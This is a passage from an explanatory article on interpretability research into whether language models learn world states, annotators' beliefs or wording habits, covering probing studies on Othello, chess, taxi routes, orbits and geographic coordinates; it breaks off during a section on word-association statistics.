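# Whose Latent Variables a Model Learns: the World's, the Annotators' or the Text's

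## Three sources behind human-produced data

Large language models and many other machine learning systems learn from records that people made, such as text they wrote, labels they gave and answers they preferred. Each record depends on the state of the world, on the beliefs, skill and aims of the person who made it, and on habits of wording and selection that reflect neither. A model can fit the records well by learning any one of these or a mixture, and its accuracy on more records of the same kind does not show which it has learned. This matters when developers want a model to learn something that people record imperfectly, such as the facts of a disputed case or what people value.

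The sentence "it rained in Leeds" depends on the weather in Leeds. It also depends on the writer, who may have stood in the rain, trusted a forecast or mixed up two days, and who had some reason to write, such as to complain, explain a cancelled cricket match or warn a friend. Finally, it depends on what people bother to write down and how they phrase it. Nobody writes about most wet afternoons in Leeds, and when people do, some write "it rained" and others write "it chucked it down".

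A latent variable is a quantity that helps produce the data but never appears in it. If someone writes "It is raining," the rain, the writer's belief about the rain and the writer's reason for mentioning it are all latent variables. The generating process is the chain that leads from the world through a person to a text or a label. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes one version, in which a person forms an intention to communicate based on their beliefs about the world and desires about its future, then turns that intention into an utterance. A training corpus contains only the utterances.

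What people choose to mention can by itself make text differ greatly from the world. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) recall in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", because breathing is too obvious to mention. In their own study, annotators described the same photographs under several sets of instructions, and mentioned number and position two to three times as often under some instructions as under others. The researchers also estimate that only 0.1% of the roughly two billion captions in LAION, a web corpus, express a spatial relation visible in the picture, and collecting more captions of the same kind does not change that proportion.

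Whether people write about the weather depends on what weather they expect. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, examined 2.18 billion tweets from the continental United States. Unusual cold made people post about the weather, but after about five years of the same unusual cold it no longer did. People might have adapted and suffered less, or they might merely have stopped being surprised. The volume of weather posts could not distinguish these explanations, so the researchers also measured the mood of posts that did not mention weather. Mood stayed as low as before, which suggests that people had stopped being surprised but had not adapted.

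### What a next-word predictor has to track

Developers first train a base model, a language model that only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, usually with example answers and people's judgements of its outputs. Those judgements bring a second group of people, the annotators, into the generating process.

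For the base model's task, probability theory gives the form of the best possible prediction:

P(next | text) = Σ_z P(next | text, z) · P(z | text)

Here z is one complete setting of the latent variables, which includes a state of the world, a person with certain beliefs and aims, and a habit of wording. P(z | text) is the posterior, the probability of that setting given the text so far. P(next | text, z) is the probability of the next word given the text so far if that setting is the true one. The sum runs over all settings and weights each one's next-word probability by its posterior.

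Suppose the text so far ends "it rained in Leeds, so the", and the writer must be either a cricketer or a gardener. Cricketers continue with "match" 50% of the time and gardeners 2% of the time. If the text makes it 30% likely that the writer is a cricketer, the probability of "match" is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.164. An earlier mention of a bowler might raise the 30% to 90%, which would make the probability of "match" 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.452. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If that word is "match", the penalty is about 0.79 for a model that uses the mention of a bowler and about 1.81 for a model that doesn't.

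The sum does not distinguish between latent variables that are facts, beliefs or turns of phrase. Training favours tracking each one only to the extent that it affects the next word. If a writer wrongly believes it rained, their next sentence will follow that belief, perhaps by mentioning wet grass, and a predictor that relied on the true weather would do worse on that text. Andreas demonstrated this on a small scale with an artificial encyclopedia written by three kinds of author, each with its own set of beliefs. The 10,000 training articles had no author labels, yet five tokens into a new article, the kind of author could be identified from a small network's internal state with 98% accuracy.

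How much of the past does a predictor need to keep? Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, answer with a notion from Bayesian statistics. A summary s of the text so far is a predictive sufficient statistic if predicting from the summary is as good as predicting from everything:

P(next | text) = P(next | s(text))

To predict the next toss of a coin with unknown bias, it is enough to know the number of heads and the number of tosses, because the order doesn't matter. If a hidden state that changes over time produces the symbols, the posterior over the next state is enough to predict the next symbol. If one of a fixed list of hypotheses produced the whole sequence, the posterior over those hypotheses is enough.

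Zhang and colleagues then trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on artificial data of each kind and looked for these summaries in the networks' internal numbers. On data with four hidden states and 64 symbols, a linear readout recovered the posterior over the coming state with about 91% accuracy. The same kind of readout reached only 60% on a closely related quantity, the coming state on the single most probable path through all the states. In another test, the network was given ten numbers from one bell curve. The researchers could recover the mean and spread of the ten well from its internal state, and the last number exactly, but the other nine only imprecisely, so the internal state held roughly the information needed for prediction.

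Large models do something similar with processes that they meet only in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models 20,000-letter sequences from 40 artificial processes with hidden states, 30 of them newly designed. Linear readouts recovered the posterior over hidden states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. In one family of processes, though, the posterior and the next-letter probabilities are linear transformations of each other, so no linear readout, however accurate, could show which of the two a model represented.

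### When the data cannot decide

That difficulty is an example of non-identifiability. A latent variable is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it, meaning that no explanation with different latent variables predicts the same distribution. Even unlimited data would reveal only this distribution, so a variable that isn't identifiable can't be recovered from a sample of any size.

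Suppose someone in Leeds posts every evening whether it rained that day, and it rains on 30% of days. The reporter posts "rain" with probability 0.9 when it rained and mistakenly posts it with probability 0.2 when it did not. Rain reports then appear on 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.27 + 0.14 = 41% of days. A perfect reporter in a city where it rains on 41% of days would also post "rain" on 41% of days. If the weather and the reporter's mistakes on one day are independent of those on any other, every possible sequence of reports has the same probability under both explanations, so no number of posts could show which is correct.

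Other explanations also fit. It could rain on half of all days, with a reporter who never reports rain on a dry day but misses 18% of rainy days. Or the reporter could ignore the window and post "rain" at random on 41% of evenings, in which case the posts carry no information about the weather.

These accounts assign the same probability to every report but differ on how strongly a report indicates rain. Given a post of "rain", the probability that it rained is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 66%, if the reporter is careless, and 100% if the reporter is perfect. A model trained to predict the posts needs only the number 0.41, whichever account is true, so it can predict optimally without any internal variable that corresponds to rain.

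Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, count three unknowns (the true prevalence, the rate at which the test detects the disease, and the rate at which it clears healthy people) but only one observed proportion. One remedy is to use outside information about the unknowns, though the estimate then depends on that information. Another is to add more tests, or more reporters in the rain example, provided their errors are independent. Tests that share a biological basis tend to be wrong on the same cases, and so do people with the same schooling.

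The prediction formula does not determine what z represents, because it is an identity of probability theory and holds for any choice of z. One can write the same predictions as a sum over states of the weather, states of the reporter's mind, or arbitrary codes that match neither. Real text gives more evidence about the weather than a single series of yes-or-no reports does, because many people describe the same storm, and its effects also appear in reports of train delays and abandoned matches. Anyone who claims that all these reports are wrong in the same way also has to explain why their errors agree.

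### A limit on recovering what a speaker meant

Another obstacle remains even when somebody supplies the true values of the latent variable. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, treat communication as three linked random variables: the meaning M that a speaker intends, the context C, and the utterance U. They ask how often any system could recover M from U alone. The answer turns on the uncertainty about meaning that the utterance leaves, which splits in two:

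H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H measures uncertainty. The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains for a listener who has the context, and the second is the information that context adds to the utterance.

Their first theorem covers a finite set of k possible meanings. Whatever representation a system computes from the utterance, and whatever decoder then guesses the meaning, the probability p of a correct guess satisfies

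p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(k − 1)

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Since p stands on both sides, one solves for the largest value that fits. With ten equally likely meanings and an utterance that rules out none of them, the bound comes to 0.1, which is blind guessing. The proof combines Fano's inequality, a standard link between uncertainty and error rates, with the fact that processing an utterance cannot add information about its meaning. The second theorem extends the result to continuous meanings such as colours, where success means a guess within some distance ε of the target. It places reference points at least 2ε apart in the space of meanings and bounds the chance of picking the right one.

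The model behind the theorems assumes that the speaker and listener share a context, and that the speaker sends a single utterance, which the listener cannot ask about. The system under study receives the utterance without the context. The main theorems require the space of meanings to be finite or bounded, but appendices relax this requirement if nearly all the probability lies in a bounded region.

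Cheng and Cotterell tested the bounds using artificial languages and two natural tasks. Mandarin speakers may drop a pronoun that context makes clear, and they dropped one in 20.3% of the lines in a set of about 905,000 television subtitles. The theorem limits accuracy at naming the intended pronoun from the line alone to about 93%. Decoders that used the activations of six models stayed below that limit. Copying the pronoun when it is present and guessing "I" when it is absent gives 85% accuracy, and the decoders did not do much better. In a colour-naming game, the bound was 70% at one tolerance, and no model exceeded it.

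The paper's title is broader than its theorems. The bound comes from missing context at the moment of interpretation, and it holds even for a decoder with unlimited training on correct meanings. No system can determine from "it rained in Leeds" alone whether the writer meant "bring a coat" or "the match is off", but the surrounding messages often make it clear. In the paper's model, the context C includes the earlier conversation, so a language model that reads a whole exchange has that part of C in its input. The theorems also do not prevent a language model from learning from text that rain makes grass wet.

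### Encoded, used and reported

To find out which latent variables a model has learned, researchers look at its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Their most common tool is the probe, a simple classifier or regression, usually linear, that predicts a property from the activations. To probe for rain, one would run a model on many texts about Leeds from days with known weather, record the activations h at some layer, fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b separates wet days from dry ones, and then test the probe on held-out texts. If the probe succeeds, the property is encoded, meaning that one can read it from the activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that a high score is evidence only of correlation, since later layers may never use the information.

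A probe may succeed because the activations encode a different property from the one it was trained to find. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which may be accurate because it identifies the word, since many words belong to only one category. Rain, a writer's belief in rain and the word "rained" also occur together in most sentences, so a probe fitted to ordinary sentences could succeed by detecting any of them. Distinguishing them requires texts in which one occurs without another, such as a diary entry whose writer wrongly believes it rained, or a description of a downpour that never names it.

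A model uses a property if the property affects its output, and establishing this requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, which *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits to Elazar and colleagues, researchers delete the information that a probe relies on and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect the property's importance for the task. Balcells and colleagues instead wrote a different posterior over hidden states into the activations. The models' predictions moved towards those the new posterior implied, while an arbitrary posterior had no such effect. This is good evidence that the models use the posterior, although part of the effect may come from the next-letter probabilities it contains.

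A network can also encode a variable many layers before it uses it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) studied how an 80-layer Llama model represents its conversation partner's unstated expertise. At layer 8, a probe identified the correct one of four expertise levels 79% of the time. But inserting the difference between expert and novice activations at that layer moved a readout at the last layer by only 1% of the full amount, while inserting the corresponding difference at layer 36 moved it by 86%. Later insertions have fewer layers in which to fade, so the change in the model's predicted words is better evidence. Late insertions replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens, and insertions at layer 8 replaced almost none. The study covers one model and 28 conversations, all written by a version of that model.

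A model may encode a property but fail to report it, meaning that it doesn't state the property when asked. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe picked the right value from about fifty candidates on 74% of the trials where the model gave a wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Inside-Out* for facts such as who wrote a book or married whom. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from each of three models, added the true answer where it was missing, and counted how often a score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. Scores from a probe did better than any score based on the models' own output probabilities, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

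Such a probe may still detect something that other models share, rather than a model's own knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes on a model's own activations with probes on another model's, both trained to predict whether the first model answers correctly. The advantage of the model's own activations nearly vanished on random samples of questions, since models tend to fail on the same hard questions. On questions where the models disagreed, the advantage returned for facts but not for mathematical reasoning. Question difficulty cannot explain the result of Gekhman and colleagues, because they ranked answers to the same question. A shared sense of which answers sound plausible might explain part of it, since most models learned from much the same text.

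## Board positions and player skill in models trained on game records

The record of a board game lists the moves but not the board positions. Anyone who knows the rules can replay the moves and work out what stands on every square, so researchers can check a probe against the exact value of a variable that never appears in the training data. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed testing language models on chess for this reason. If people played the games, the moves also depend on their skill. A model that predicts the next move could therefore learn about the board, about the players, or only about which moves tend to follow which.

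### Othello-GPT and its board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs, and every trapped disc changes colour. A disc can change colour many times, so its current colour depends on the whole sequence of moves.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next Othello move from the moves before it. Each of the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc was one token, and nothing in the input indicated that the squares form a grid. One version learned from 20 million games in which a program made random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 games between human players.

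On new games, the synthetic version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the championship version's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the synthetic training data.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer of the synthetic version, against about 26% for random weights. On the championship version, they got 9.4% wrong.

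Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had been trained to predict the wrong variable. They trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. The rules treat both colours alike, so a model needs only this distinction to find legal moves. To recover the colour, a probe would have to read "mine" as black on odd turns and white on even turns, which a weighted sum can't do. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same pattern, with 99.5% accuracy.

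Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses its internal board by editing that board. They left the list of moves unchanged and adjusted the activations in the later layers until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. They then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, counting both missing and illegal moves, against 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, and that memorised games therefore could not cover, with 0.06 errors against 2.59.

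Nanda and colleagues achieved the same with a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the vector of activations, p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square, and α sets the strength of the change. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors, and erasing one left 0.02. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the probing to several other language models and to both kinds of game.

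In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, published in The Gradient, Li compares the model to a crow outside a window. The crow hears two friends call out their Othello moves and starts calling legal moves itself. The friends find birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like their board. When one of them rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

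### A chess model that encodes the board and the players

No player produced the synthetic Othello games, so the board is the only latent variable worth tracking in them. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, instead trained two models on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The training text was only the list of moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models predicted it one character at a time. One model had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. Lichess stores the players' Elo ratings, which summarise their results against other players, but the training text did not include them.

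The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, which plays at a rating of about 1300. Karvonen checked 100 of its games, and by the tenth turn none of them matched any game in the training data.

Karvonen trained linear probes to classify each square of the board as empty or holding one of 12 kinds of piece. The best were right on 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Karvonen also trained a probe to estimate White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for random weights, but most players in the data had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a crude guess would have a small average error. Karvonen therefore trained a second probe only to separate players rated below 1550 from those rated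 above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for random weights.

Karvonen then edited each variable. For the board, he found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square, without changing the text. The unedited model often still moved that piece, so only 40.5% of its moves were legal on a board without it. The edit raised this to 92.0%, though it also made the positions of other pieces less distinct.

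For skill, he took the average activations in 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average in 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding the resulting vector to the larger model's activations in ordinary games raised its score against Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it lowered the score to 11.9%. The drop is weak evidence by itself, because almost any damage to the model would make it play worse, although over 98% of its moves were still legal.

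Games that began with 20 random moves provide better evidence. The model scored 16.7% from these positions, and adding the skill vector raised this to 43.2%. The rating probe classified 99.4% of such games as played by weak players. Karvonen attributes the low score to the model predicting a weak player's moves, although it could find better ones.

No weak player had made those random moves. A rating describes a person's results over many games, but the model has only the moves of one game, and a strong player having a bad day can look like a weak player. The skill that the model encodes is therefore an estimate of how strong the player is, based on how well they have played so far.

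### Why human moves reward both

The best prediction of a human move needs both the board position and the player's skill. The position determines which moves are possible and what each would lead to, and skill affects which one the player chooses.

Suppose a player leaves a pawn undefended as a trap. Weak players take it 70% of the time and strong players 5% of the time. If the opponent is equally likely to be weak or strong, the probability of the capture is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.375. If the opponent's earlier moves make it 90% likely that they are strong, the probability falls to 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.115. When the opponent then declines the pawn, the training penalty is about 0.12 for a model that used the earlier moves to estimate skill and 0.47 for one that did not. A model that did not track the board could not use its estimate of skill here, because it would have no record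 of the undefended pawn.

The probes' accuracy at different layers fits this account. In Karvonen's larger model, the board probes came close to their best accuracy at layer 12 of 16, and the rating probe reached its best only at the last layer. He suggests that the model computes the board position and a range of possible moves, and that its estimate of skill then affects which move it selects.

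The two Othello models differ in a similar way. Li and colleagues edited one square at a time and measured how much the probability of the predicted move changed. In the model trained on synthetic games, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal. Many other squares mattered in the model trained on championship games, as one would expect if it predicts moves people chose in order to win.

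### One coherent state or many local rules

A model might also predict legal moves using many local rules that don't together represent a consistent board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that making legal moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the board. In their example, two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

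Two states can allow the same next move and differ only many moves later. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations in two tests:

- **Compression:** if two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction:** if two sequences lead to different states, some continuations are possible after one but not the other, and the model should separate them too. Recall is the share of these continuations that it separates.

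A model "allows" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%.

The researchers applied the tests to taxi routes. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated directions between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some routes were the shortest possible, some were the shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and others were random walks. Each training sequence contained the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions.

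The transformers did very well by the usual measures. Almost all their predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of points. The transformers did much worse on the two new tests and on a detour test, in which the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one. The researchers also ran all these tests on Li and colleagues' two Othello models.

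| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid sequences, no detours | Valid sequences, detours at 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest routes, altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% |
| Synthetic Othello | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

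The synthetic Othello model, whose board representation Li et al. and Nanda et al. edited, passes every test. The objection therefore does not apply to all game-playing models, and the championship model's failure needs a separate explanation. Karvonen suspected that it was trained on too few games, and his chess model was trained on about 120 times as many. His successful edits to the chess model support this explanation, but he did not run the compression and distinction tests.

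The tests are also a poor fit for records of human choices, because they are valid only if the next move depends on the state alone. Two move orders can lead to the same chess position but suggest different players, and a good predictor should then give different probabilities for the next move. It should also give a legal but terrible move a probability below 1% if strong players never make it. A perfect predictor of expert moves could therefore fail both tests while tracking the board perfectly. This does not explain the championship model's poor results with detours, because there it made illegal moves.

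The random walks are a fairer test of whether a model has learned the map, because their turns don't reflect drivers' preference for short routes. The model trained on them failed the compression test for half of the states. The test is strict, since one turn in one of 30 sampled continuations is enough to fail a pair of sequences. The model scored 100% when the test covered only the next turn.

But random errors alone don't explain the model's mistakes. The researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes and found streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan's actual streets.

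A network can contain both local rules and a coherent representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. As the board fills up, simpler rules may be enough to find the legal moves. But when the researchers edited the model's representation of the board in the second half of games, its predictions followed the edit, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit.

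### Orbits without forces

Some of the same researchers later tested what a model carries from its training into a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them.

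The researchers then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind the model's predicted forces. It found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

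The researchers also returned to Othello. They attached random yes-or-no labels to boards, trained models on a few of these labels, and checked whether the models gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, and one without that training scored 0.71. The trained models tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. When they trained a model to output the board itself, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the correct one.

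This fits how a transformer works. Two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction for the next move, even if they lead to different games. A transformer can reread the whole list of moves at every step, so it can work out what the next move requires without keeping a complete board. The successful edits show that Othello-GPT uses its board for the task it was trained on, which is compatible with the results on new tasks.

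Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the missing forces to how the orbit model encoded coordinates. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so neighbouring positions began training with unrelated vectors. Even after training, a linear readout recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. A model that represents positions this imprecisely can't accurately calculate the distances on which the force depends.

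Liu and colleagues trained new models on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the input to keep small errors from building up. The models' encoding depended on how much of the orbit they received. With 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. With two positions, they recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

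Kepler described orbits as ellipses and Newton explained them by forces, and both descriptions predict the same path for a single planet. The orbits therefore could not determine which description a model would learn, and the result depended on the length of the model's input. Both the ellipses and the forces are facts about the world, and the models that encoded ellipses made better long-range predictions. However, Liu and colleagues used only probes, which showed what quantities the models encode but not whether the models use them. They also did not repeat the test on new tasks that the earlier model had failed.

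### Separating the model's knowledge from the probe's

A probe can also succeed when the activations store only a list of moves, because a powerful enough probe could learn the rules from its own training examples and work out the board. Comparing the trained model with one that has random weights does not rule this out, because training might only have made the moves easier to read.

Jin and Rinard (2024) devised a control for this in *Latent Causal Probing*. They used a language model with 350 million parameters and an artificial world in which a robot moves around an eight-by-eight grid. Each training text contained the starting grid, the final grid and the program of 6 to 10 instructions, such as "move" or "turn right", that led from one to the other, but none of the grids in between. They trained probes to predict, after each instruction, the robot's position, its direction and whether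 it faced a rock.

They then changed what the instructions mean, so that "turn right" might turn the robot left, and worked out where the robot would have gone under the altered rules. They trained a new probe to predict these alternative states from the same activations. The altered rules are exactly as complicated as the real ones, so a probe that does all the work itself should learn either set equally well. If the real states are easier to predict, the language model must have contributed something:

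acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) > 0

Here acc is the probe's accuracy, M stands for the real rules and M′ for the altered ones. The first letter in the brackets gives the rules behind the model's training text, and the second gives the rules the probe has to follow.

The difference was positive in all their experiments, but much smaller than the raw accuracies. For states after 6 to 10 instructions, probes with one and two hidden layers were right about 48% and 51% of the time, and the language model contributed 12 and 15 percentage points of that. For states after 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 instructions, the same probes were more accurate, at about 52% and 58%, but the model contributed only 4 and 7 points. Anyone who looked only at raw accuracy would have concluded that the model contained more information about the second group.

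The groups also differ in whether the training text shows the robot's state. Every program in the text ends after 6 to 10 instructions, so the text shows the state at those points but never after only 1 to 5 instructions. In principle, "put marker" could send the robot to a random place and the next instruction could bring it back, and the text would look the same. The text alone therefore can't determine the early states. The model's small but positive contribution there suggests that it extended the ordinary rules to steps whose results it had never seen.

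### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

The latent variables of ordinary language can't be calculated from a set of rules, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added an artificial one. He had Gemma, an open language model from Google, write 400,000 short documents while a hidden state, which took values from 1 to 8, slightly changed its choice of words. For each state, Jerpelea chose a direction unrelated to the others and added it to Gemma's activations while that state was active. After each token, the state stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring.

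Since he knew these probabilities and could run Gemma in every state, Jerpelea could calculate the exact posterior over the hidden state:

b_t(j) ∝ P_j(x_t | earlier text) · Σ_i b_{t−1}(i) T_ij

b_t(j) is the probability of state j after token x_t, T_ij is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and P_j is the probability Gemma assigns to x_t in state j. The sum is a prediction of the current state from the previous one, and P_j is used to correct it for the new token.

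Jerpelea trained a small transformer, with 110 million parameters, on the documents alone. A linear readout of its activations matched the posterior with an R² of 0.49. The readout identified the correct state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the exact posterior and 12.5% for random guessing. The model recovered much of the information in the text about a drifting habit of wording unrelated to the text's subject.

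It is less clear how much the model learned about how the state moves. Jerpelea trained a second model on text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven, and it still reached an R² of 0.41 on the original documents. Most of the first model's score therefore comes from recognising the current habit of wording, and perhaps 0.08 from having learned the ring. The two models did equally well on the part of each document before the first change of state, where having learned the ring is no help.

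The ring also appears in the first model's representations of the eight states. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, again using only text before the first change, so that memory of a neighbouring state could not create a false ring. He then fitted a circle to the averages for each of the 2,520 possible orders of the states. The true order fitted best, although the circle accounted for only 38% of the variation between the averages. In the second model, and in a third trained on text without the hidden variable, the true order fitted no better than most others. Jerpelea did not edit the represented state, so his study shows that the model encodes the planted variable but not that the model uses it.

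## Places and dates in language models and in word statistics

Anyone can look up where a city is or when a famous person died, and people write about cities and famous deaths in ordinary text, so researchers don't have to plant anything. A model trained on that text might learn where places are, or it might learn only which words tend to appear with each name. Words such as "prairie" or "monsoon" reveal a good deal about a place's location without amounting to a map.

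### Coordinates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of place and time in Llama-2, a family of open language models from Meta. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world with their latitudes and longitudes. Five similar lists covered places in the United States, places in New York City, historical figures with their years of death, songs, films and books with their release dates, and newspaper headlines with their publication dates. They trained linear probes to predict the coordinates or dates from the activations at each name's last token, then tested the probes on names left out of the training.

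They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. Always guessing the average scores 0, and doing worse than that gives a negative score. For places around the world, R² was 0.88 for the model with 7 billion parameters and 0.91 for the one with 70 billion. For years of death, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.84. Probes with a hidden layer did little better than linear ones.

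Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that these models learn more than superficial statistics and have the "basic ingredients of a world model". They also raised the objection that a model might encode only which country a place is in, with a separate direction in its activations for each country. A probe could then assign the right latitude to each direction and produce a map that the model does not contain.

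Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place in the missing country, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than the place itself. Random placement would give an average error of 0.5. For the largest model, leaving countries out raised the error from 0.07 to only 0.16. The probes generally put a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a map, because the model might instead encode regions that cross national borders.

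### The same probes on static word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, fitted the same kind of probe to static word vectors. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from the words it occurs with, so "Paris" has the same vector in a sentence about Texas as in one about France. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each place name, without passing the name through a network. Probes on three standard collections of vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, reached an R² of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59 respectively for coordinates, and between 0.42 and 0.57 for years of death.

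Averaging cannot distinguish between places that share a name, such as Paris. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector. The vector is based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it shares links with. The table compares these vectors with Llama-2 and with Pythia, another open language model, on the 5,984 test places that have an article vector.

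| Representation | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| fastText, average of the words in the name | 0.59 | 0.62 | 3,038 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector for the identified place | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

On years of death, the article vectors reached 0.80 and Llama-2-7B reached 0.82, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

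In the table, the article vectors equal Pythia on R² and come fairly close to Llama-2, but their median error is twice Pythia's and three times Llama-2's. R² squares the errors, so putting a few places on the wrong continent lowers it more than moderate imprecision everywhere, and the language models seem to be precise about most places and badly wrong about some.

The comparison also favours the article vectors in one respect, because Barenholtz supplied the identity of each place, which a language model has to work out from the name. The vectors were trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the list of places. The results show that fixed word associations can support most of the probe's success, measured by R², once the place is known, but not that Llama-2 relies on the same associations.

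### How associations produce circles, lines and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such vectors contain a map. Their theory starts from how often two words appear near each other. Let P_ij be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and let P_i and P_j be the probabilities of each word by itself. The association between the two words is

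M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)]

This score is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance predicts, positive if more often, and negative if less often. Methods such as Word2Vec choose vectors whose dot products match these scores about as closely as the number of dimensions allows.

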